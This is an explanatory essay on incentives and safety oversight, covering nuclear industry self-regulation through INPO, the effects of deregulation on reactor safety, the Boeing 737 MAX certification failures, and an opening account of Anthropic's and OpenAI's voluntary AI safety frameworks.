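An invented example shows why operators might want to supervise one another. Suppose an accident at one of 100 reactors would cost its owner $2 billion and cost the owners of the other 99 $100 million per reactor. A precaution costs $3 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 2,000. The plant's owner has no financial reason to take it, because it is worth only $1 million a year to them. It is worth about $6 million a year to the whole industry, so the other owners would gain by making this one take it. But the owners have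 no financial reason to count harm to the public beyond what they must pay for, so even a perfectly organised industry would take too few precautions.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, less than two months after a presidential commission urged the industry to set its own standards. The political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's first decade in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the risk that an accident at one utility's plant would harm them all.

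### How INPO rates a plant

About every two years, INPO sends a team, including some employees of other utilities, to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches operators, interviews staff and looks at the equipment. It compares what it sees with the best practice in the industry, whereas the NRC checks whether a plant meets its legal requirements. INPO should therefore tell managers who believe that compliance equals safety, as managers at Davis-Besse did, about shortcomings that break no NRC rule.

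INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. It tells the company its rating privately, but once a year it also reveals the ratings to all the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting. In Rees's account, INPO's president started with the best performers, who were congratulated, and worked down to the worst. The executives whose plants rated worst then had to discuss their problems in front of peers who understood the business and might have to pay for their mistakes.

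INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. Rees describes how it criticised Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the NRC found control-room staff asleep there and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, which helped to remove both the president and the chairman soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers still had to fear an agency that could close its plant.

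The economists Wolak and Taylor, who looked to nuclear power for lessons in regulating financial risk, also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. They warn that changes in the electricity industry's structure have created new conflicts between public safety and a company's finances.

### What insurance adds

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that utilities set up in 1980, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its plant, and that threat is much stronger than the threat of a higher premium.

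A separate pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the private liability cover and uses its own score. After a reactor's first two years of operation, the score reflects radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the integrity of the containment building. When this cover was $160 million, the average premium was about $800,000 a year. Depending on its record, a reactor could pay up to 20% less or 30% more than that, a difference of about $400,000 between the best and worst reactors. Under Pilgrim's 1989 pay formula, a reactor outside the dead band lost that much in a day and a half offline. Any effect of insurance on decisions probably came mainly from the risk of losing cover and from the insurers' inspections.

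### Ratings that the public can't check

INPO keeps its ratings and inspection reports confidential. The main argument for this is that an engineer is more likely to describe a mistake to a visiting colleague if the description won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Utilities had also seen Massachusetts tie Pilgrim's revenue to the NRC's public SALP reviews, which state regulators can't do with INPO's ratings as long as they stay private. Some financial pressure remains, because insurance premiums depend partly on the ratings and some utilities have used an INPO index in executives' bonus plans.

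The objection is that people who live near a plant can't find out whether the industry considers it one of the worst. They have to trust an organisation the plant's owner helps to fund. Before 1987, INPO knew much more than the public about the problems at Peach Bottom. Independent researchers can't test whether plants with poor ratings go on to have more accidents, so even INPO's admirers rely heavily on what insiders say about it.

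Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, sued to get some of this material. INPO had given the NRC reports on incidents at plants on condition that the agency not release them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them, ruling that an agency may keep confidential any information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for an engineer's account of a mistake than for a single overall rating. INPO could, for example, publish its ratings after ten years. This would still embarrass some companies, but few of the executives responsible would be in the same jobs. Outsiders could at last check how much the ratings had predicted.

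### What the NRC feared in 1997

INPO was easier to run because most utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. In the late 1990s, many states began to let power companies compete. A regulated utility could charge customers for its costs plus a return on its investment, but an independent owner would have to cover its costs by selling electricity at the market price.

The NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) set out two main concerns: money for dismantling old reactors, which an owner might lack if a plant closed early, and safe operation. In 1984 the NRC had stopped reviewing most utilities' finances before licensing them to operate reactors, because it assumed regulated rates would pay for safety. Without those rates, owners might cut staff, training, maintenance and investment. The NRC was also studying two ways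 to keep a reactor online longer, by doing more maintenance while it was running and by getting more energy from each load of fuel.

The NRC had received 32 comments on a draft. The anti-nuclear group NIRS doubted that the NRC could tell how far economic pressure was already eroding safety margins, and cited the troubled Millstone plant in Connecticut. Other critics wanted the NRC to require every refuelling shutdown to last at least 250 hours, so that owners couldn't rush the work. One commenter feared that competitors would stop reporting problems to one another and that INPO might not survive. Many others expected competition to help safety, because an owner who lost money whenever the plant stopped would maintain it better. One of them added that this incentive would weaken as a plant got older.

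The NRC concluded that deregulation was compatible with adequate safety. It had found no consistent relationship between a company's financial health and its SALP scores, and planned to rely on its inspectors to notice any decline. Owners who lost their regulated rates would have to prove they could pay for safe operation, and would face stricter rules on saving money to dismantle their plants.

### Output after the sales

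Utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Because the rest stayed under the old system, economists could compare the two groups. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unsold plants from the change at the sold ones. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold plants and from 2 to 1.3 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.3 a year. This removes any trend that affects all plants equally, such as better training through INPO.

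Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used this comparison to study output. They found that deregulation and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies were together associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. Each year, the extra electricity was worth $2.5 billion at average wholesale prices and avoided about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the effect on output with additional years of data.

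Deregulation may not have this effect everywhere. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) extended the analysis to reactors around the world and found that results varied widely by country, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. American plants also outperformed those in rich countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more completely. Something else about American plants evidently mattered, and INPO is one of several possible explanations.

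The sales also made it more expensive to stop a reactor. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), a summary of the research, reports that an hour of operation at a typical plant brought in about $120,000 of profit. At that rate, stopping one reactor at a two-reactor plant would cost about $1.4 million a day. This is five times the charge under Pilgrim's formula outside its dead band, though Pilgrim's reactor was smaller and the two dollar figures date from about twenty years apart.

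An owner facing that loss has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to put off a ten-day repair until the next refuelling shutdown. If an accident would cost $2 billion, as in the Pilgrim example, waiting saves money unless it raises the chance of an accident by more than about 1 in 140. The equivalent threshold at Pilgrim was 1 in 730.

### Safety after the sales

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) applied the same method to safety and found that it had improved after the sales, even as output rose. Her measures included fires, workers' radiation doses, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. In an article for the London School of Economics, she wrote that the individual estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but that the results held up under several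 versions of the analysis. She attributed the improvement to independent owners managing and maintaining their plants better, because an unsafe event could lead to a long and costly shutdown.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the result for initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman responded in a comment in the same journal. An effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that the sales improved safety. But neither study found the decline in safety that the critics had predicted in 1997.

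Most of these measures cover problems that also cost an owner money fairly soon. A malfunction that shuts down the reactor harms both safety and revenue, so competition should reduce it. The measures are less informative about an emergency pump that sits idle for years, or about slow damage that has not yet stopped the plant. Hausman acknowledged that the most important risk, a catastrophe, can't be measured directly. She also thought that limits on owners' liability made their private incentives inadequate, and that her result might not hold without strict safety rules and a regulator able to close a plant.

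Her last caveat was that owners of plants about to close might skip repairs that would not pay off in time. Pilgrim's owner, Entergy, later faced this incentive. The NRC moved the plant to category 4 of its action matrix in September 2015, and the following month Entergy announced that it would close the plant by 2019, citing low electricity prices and rising costs. The NRC kept Pilgrim under extra inspection and returned it to the best category in early 2019, a few months before it shut permanently. Pilgrim's problems had begun before the announcement, so the closure plan didn't cause them, but Entergy had to pay for improvements that would bring in revenue for only a few years.

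INPO survived deregulation, and its chief executive presented the industry's results to a Senate committee in 2019. Competing producers still had reason to share safety information, because an accident at a rival's plant would hurt them too.

### Profits and past performance

The NRC had commissioned research on whether a company's finances predict its plants' safety. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992) used public data on American commercial plants and their owners to test whether spending, profitability, violations and past results in the preceding years predicted each plant's emergency shutdowns, safety system failures, significant events and other indicators in 1987–88. It used a statistical model suited to counts of uncommon events.

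Different indicators had different predictors. The most consistent was the plant's own past performance, as plants with many safety problems in one period tended to have many in the next. The Union of Concerned Scientists later observed similar persistence in the NRC's ratings. In a separate analysis, Nichols and colleagues tested whether profit growth and a company's commitment to nuclear power predicted violations and reliability over five years. The relationship was curved, so safety did not rise or fall steadily with profit. The researchers also cautioned that industry-wide patterns can't predict when an individual plant will get into trouble.

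This made a company's accounts a poor substitute for NRC inspections of its plants. The study is weaker evidence about incentives, because performance can persist for many reasons, including old equipment, weak managers and a shortage of money.

### The industry's own evidence

The most confident claim that safety and output go together comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying organisation and the successor to NUMARC. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) calls the two "inextricably linked". INPO contributed to the report, which draws on public data from INPO and the NRC.

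| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of time plants were able to run | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) |
| Median automatic shutdowns per plant per year | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Plants with all-green NRC ratings | About 75% (first year, from 2000) | 100% (end of 2019) |

Refuelling shutdowns also shortened to about a third of their early-1990s length, while workers' total radiation dose and accident rate fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. These figures are good evidence that plants could raise output without having more accidents and breakdowns.

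They are much weaker evidence that output and safety cause each other to improve. Two figures that both rise for forty years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, INPO spread good practice, and engineers replaced unreliable equipment. Any of these could have improved both figures.

The measures themselves also create some of the link. An emergency shutdown counts against safety and automatically reduces output. The index that INPO's chief executive showed the Senate combines 12 areas of safety and reliability, including the share of time a plant is able to run, so a plant that runs for longer will score better even if nothing else changes.

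NEI's strongest figure comes from the NRC's computer models, which suggest that better equipment and fewer malfunctions reduced the risk of core damage by a factor of three to seven at representative plants. But a model can only include hazards that somebody has thought of, and the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse in 2001 left out corrosion. The perfect ratings at the end of 2019 are also less impressive than they look, because the NRC had set the thresholds so that about 95% of the industry would have been green in 1997–98, and the industry then improved.

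NEI has an interest in the conclusion because it wants regulators to focus on the largest calculated risks and spend less time on small ones. Comparisons between sold and unsold plants are a better test than NEI's trends, and they support the more modest claim that output rose without a visible loss of safety.

### Can a deadline become the regulator's target?

Both INPO's influence and Hausman's findings depended on the NRC's willingness to shut down a plant. Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order behind the current review of the Reactor Oversight Process, also gives the NRC a measurable target. The agency has at most 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most a year to decide on an application to keep an existing one running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect from applicants, so a slow review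 would cost the agency money.

In the order, the government argues that hourly billing rewards the NRC for long reviews. It states that only two reactors approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and criticises the agency for trying to protect people from remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. The government wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, for economic and national security reasons. Delay does cause harm that the NRC's safety indicators don't record, since coal and gas plants pollute the air while a reactor waits for its licence.

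Eighteen months is fast by historical standards. A 1971 court ruling required the NRC's predecessor to write its own environmental reviews. Before the ruling, reviews averaged 14 months for a construction permit and later another 21 months for an operating licence, according to Benson. Operating-licence reviews under way at the time of the ruling averaged 46 months.

Benson also compared the length of these reviews with the reactors' later safety records. After adjusting for reactors' age and technical features, he found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported low-level safety incidents. If the relationship were causal and held for large changes, halving the review time would lead to about 32% more incidents. Benson warns that his data can't establish cause, and the reactors are decades old, but the result is evidence that the extra time wasn't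 all wasted.

The multitask model suggests that a deadline could weaken safety reviews, because the public can measure the length of a review to the day, while a missed design flaw may stay hidden for decades. Staff who are short of time could accept a weaker answer to a safety question or stop asking it. The agency could also change its standards so that fewer questions arise. Under the order, the NRC must reconsider the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. At the Energy Department, which has its own safety rules, dropping this principle could expose workers to up to five times as much radiation, according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026). Scientists still disagree about the harm from low doses, which is a reason to review the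 principle, but the government ordering the review also wants faster approvals.

In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf argue that unrealistic schedules put undue pressure on regulators to license new designs. They attribute much of the hurry to AI companies, which want electricity within a few years, although a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Some of these companies are also investing in the firms that would supply the electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licence applications. In their view, an application is meant to make engineers reason about why a plant is safe, and engineers who produce the document faster may skip that reasoning.

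Their report warns about incentives but does not show that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor. The warning does have some grounds. The Inspector General concluded that the cost of a shutdown had swayed NRC staff in the Davis-Besse case in 2001. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The dismissal gives the remaining commissioners a reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

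The NRC could meet the new deadlines for decisions by rejecting applications that leave serious questions open. In January 2022 it rejected an application from Oklo, a company developing a small reactor, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. If the NRC stops rejecting weak applications as the deadlines take effect, that will be a sign that speed has become its actual goal.

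## Boeing's 737 MAX and the aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing and Airbus compete much more directly than regulated nuclear utilities did, because an airline that dislikes one company's offer can order from the other. In 2011, competition from Airbus led Boeing to update its 1960s 737 design instead of replacing it. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous version could switch to the new one, the 737 MAX, without training in a flight simulator. Two MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

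Much of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report is more reliable on what Boeing's documents contain than on why people acted as they did.

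### The promise to airlines

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial division told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new small aircraft was probably the right answer. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus planes but also committed to 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing formally announced the new model in August. An industry analyst put the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new design.

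The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another. Its training levels run from Level A, which can consist of reading printed material, to Level E. Boeing made Level B, which requires no simulator, a design objective for the MAX. Avoiding simulator training suited airlines because simulators were scarce and training takes pilots off duty. Keeping the cockpits similar could also help safety, since crews who move between them have fewer differences to remember.

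In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. Under the contract, Boeing would have to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the price cut would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million if Southwest used all its options. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7% to 8% of that.

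By January 2020 the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Avoiding a $391 million discount makes financial sense unless doing so raises the chance of such a loss by more than about 2 percentage points. Boeing's incentive was larger than the discount, because other airlines might also have asked for concessions or bought from Airbus.

Boeing rewarded people for meeting these targets. After the first flight in 2016, it gave the MAX's chief project engineer stock for keeping to the schedule, and it gave its technical pilots an award for developing the Level B training. In 2017 the chief technical pilot talked a foreign airline out of using simulators for the MAX, and that December he boasted to a colleague that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Bloomberg later reported that the airline was Lion Air, which operated the plane that crashed in Indonesia.

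The training level was supposed to reflect how much two aircraft differed. Once Boeing was aiming for a particular level, its staff had a reason to make the differences look small.

### How the target affected MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing to keep them off the ground. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

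At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computer-based measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because the FAA might have required simulator training as a result. These two decisions are the clearest evidence that the training target influenced safety work, because the people involved recorded their reasons.

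Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 the programme's managers approved a redesign that extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again after the pilot had corrected it. The chief project engineer later told the committee that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

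Boeing's earlier analysis depended on how quickly a pilot would react. Manufacturers sort possible failures by their consequences, and failures with worse consequences have to be rarer.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew and smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
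| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it |

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds. But in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. If Boeing had planned for a reaction that slow, it would have had to make the failure 10,000 times rarer and could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

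One pilot's result is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it, and the FAA did not require Boeing to do so.

A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crews' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours on a computer.

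### What the investigators found and what Congress inferred

Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2019. They named nine contributing factors, several of which concerned Boeing's design:

- Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.
- MCAS relied on one sensor.
- The manuals and training did not mention MCAS.
- An alert that should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed did not work.

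The investigators also found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and found no valid record that mechanics had tested it after installing it. The same fault had occurred on the plane's previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely, but the captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log. The failure was therefore survivable if somebody diagnosed it, as Boeing had assumed, but the next crew didn't know what was wrong.

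Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the faulty sensor reading to an electrical problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

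The House committee went further than the crash investigators and explained Boeing's conduct. It concluded that Boeing had a "culture of concealment" and that pressure over cost and schedule had undermined safety. Its evidence of pressure is strong and includes a countdown clock in the programme's conference room and thousands of hours cut from testing and simulator work. The evidence for deliberate concealment is mixed. Boeing planned how to play down MCAS, but the committee itself said it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the redesign with the removal of MCAS from the manual.

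The documents also don't show that managers thought MCAS might bring down a plane and accepted the risk. After a test flight in June 2016, one engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, although the pilot could end up fighting the system. This looks like a bad misjudgement by people who had reasons to prefer the reassuring answer. It differs from the normalisation of deviance because no series of harmless failures had led to it.

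Simulator training also might not have prevented the crashes. A course designed in 2016 might not have included an MCAS failure, since Boeing considered one unlikely and easy to handle. The aim of avoiding simulator training probably did more harm by influencing the design and the manuals than by depriving pilots of simulator time.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA must approve every new aircraft design, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, a company such as Boeing chooses qualified staff to act as "authorised representatives". They stay on the company's payroll while they decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of the design meet the agency's rules. Critics say AI developers certify themselves in much the same way.

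The main argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the staff and expertise to do all the work itself. An engineer who has spent years on one company's flight controls knows more about them than a government employee who sees them occasionally. Other countries' regulators delegate too, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years, during which flying became much safer. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The FAA had an interest in defending its system, but adding even half that many employees would be a huge expansion.

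Delegation was meant to let the FAA concentrate on new and safety-critical features. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail itself until after the first crash.

In 2015 one of the representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. They noticed the weakness years before the FAA did, which supports the case for using company engineers. But colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not report it. In many of these cases, the rules didn't require the representatives to report what they knew.

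In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure". Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived it, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even with only 100 responses, the margin of error on the 39% figure would be about 10 percentage points, so chance alone wouldn't explain the result. Selection is a more serious problem, because people who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond, or more afraid to. Nor does perceiving pressure mean giving in to it. The 29% figure matters more for the FAA, because it can't rely on representatives who are afraid to tell it about a problem.

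Taking work back from Boeing would not have solved everything. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 draft survey, 49% of the FAA safety employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

### The defence that the MAX complied with the rules

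Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. An internal FAA review reached the same conclusion in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but noted that some assumptions needed attention. In December 2018, FAA staff had estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

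The defence is mostly right about the design. The rules let manufacturers assume that pilots would react within a few seconds, and Boeing did so in its analysis. Certification therefore showed that MCAS was acceptable if pilots behaved as expected, but nobody had tested whether they would do so with several alarms sounding at once. Compliance was a much less reliable guide to the safety of a new function than to hazards the rule-writers already understood. Managers at Davis-Besse had made a similar mistake when they treated compliance as proof of safety.

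The MAX also complied partly because the FAA had relaxed a requirement. Nearly all newly designed airliners since 1982 have had a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing argued that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception.

Many of the planes did not comply with their approved design, which included an alert for disagreeing sensors. A software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found out in August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and it planned to wait until 2020 to correct the error. One of its authorised representatives agreed to the delay. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault.

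The committee called the crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Two new planes crashed because of the same weakness, which the rules had allowed. This is strong evidence that the rules on new software and pilot reactions were inadequate, though a single crash would not have been enough to show a flawed system, since no rules can prevent every accident.

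### Reform, and another accident

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. Whistleblowers alleged that testing of the new version was also flawed, and a Senate Commerce Committee report concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA responded that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

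In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA the power to approve or reject the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. These changes address several gaps that kept concerns about MCAS inside Boeing. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

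A month before that report, a panel covering an unused exit, called a door plug, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for rivet repairs, but nobody recorded the work, so no inspector checked that the bolts were back in place. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to Flying's *Boeing Quietly Paid $3.1M Fine Related to 2024 Door Plug Incident*. This was a manufacturing failure, unrelated to MCAS or the training target.

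The FAA also reviewed Boeing's conduct between September 2023 and February 2024 and cited hundreds of quality violations. According to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, the agency cited an employee who had pressed a representative to approve an aircraft that did not comply. Boeing was still pressuring representatives three years after Congress had banned interference. However, the representative in this case had judged the plane non-compliant, and the FAA found out about the pressure.

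The FAA's fines were small. Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 to settle 13 earlier cases. In 2021 the agency fined it another $6.6 million, partly for violating that settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Fines Boeing $6.6 Million Over Safety Pact Noncompliance, Enforcement Cases* (2021). Boeing paid the latest penalty, $3.1 million, in January 2026. It was the legal maximum and about a quarter of the profit on one MAX, based on Moody's estimate from before the crashes.

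After the door-plug accident, Boeing changed bonuses in its commercial aircraft division so that safety and quality measures would determine 60% of the 2024 annual bonus for managers, executives and other non-union staff. Financial results had previously determined 75%. The 60% share is much larger than the 10% that BP gave safety at Texas City, but its effect depends on whether the measures cover faults such as missing bolts as well as injuries.

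The criminal case against Boeing never went to trial. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The department then made a new deal worth about $1.1 billion that spared Boeing a conviction, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge over the objections of some victims' families.

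### The position in late 2026

Boeing has regained some of the authority it lost. The FAA approves each design once, but every plane also needs a certificate confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. After the crashes, the FAA issued these certificates itself for new MAX planes and later for the 787. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue them for both models in July 2026, after an eight-month review.

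On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version. It has 1,555 orders, more than 30% of the MAX order book, and is the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law (CAPA – Centre for Aviation, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The FAA required an improved angle-of-attack system. The approval also triggers safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, with deadlines in October 2027 and October 2029 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

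The MAX 10 still lacks the central alerting system that the FAA excused Boeing from installing on the original MAX. The 2020 law would have required one on any airliner certified after December 2022, but Congress lifted the requirement when it became clear that the MAX 10 would miss that date. Boeing and some pilots argued that crews who move between MAX versions could make mistakes if the alerts differed. That safety argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2020, and Congress acted on it only when the deadline threatened Boeing's sales. In return, Congress required the angle-of-attack improvements across the MAX fleet. These deal more directly with the fault behind both crashes, so passengers may have gained more than they lost.

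## Voluntary safety commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI under competition

Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the MAX, but no American agency has to approve a new AI model. The companies that train the most capable models mostly decide for themselves when one is safe enough to release. Several of them have published policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will decide. Two of the most detailed come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies can rewrite their policies, and both have added conditions that depend on what their competitors do.

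### What a safety framework promises

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then tests whether the model can do it. If it can, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The framework also states what the company promises to do if the safeguards aren't ready.

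Competition strains that promise more than any other part of the framework. A company can keep selling its models if its safeguards are ready, but if they are late, it has to choose between following the framework and keeping to its schedule. A refinery faces a similar choice when a relief valve fails inspection while fuel prices are high.

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

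A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic's policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 2,400 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 400. In the worst case, the model would pass at just under 400 units and be tested again at just under 1,600, still well below 2,400.

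If a model triggered a test before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write a better test and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards for holding such a model securely were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access and consider deleting it.

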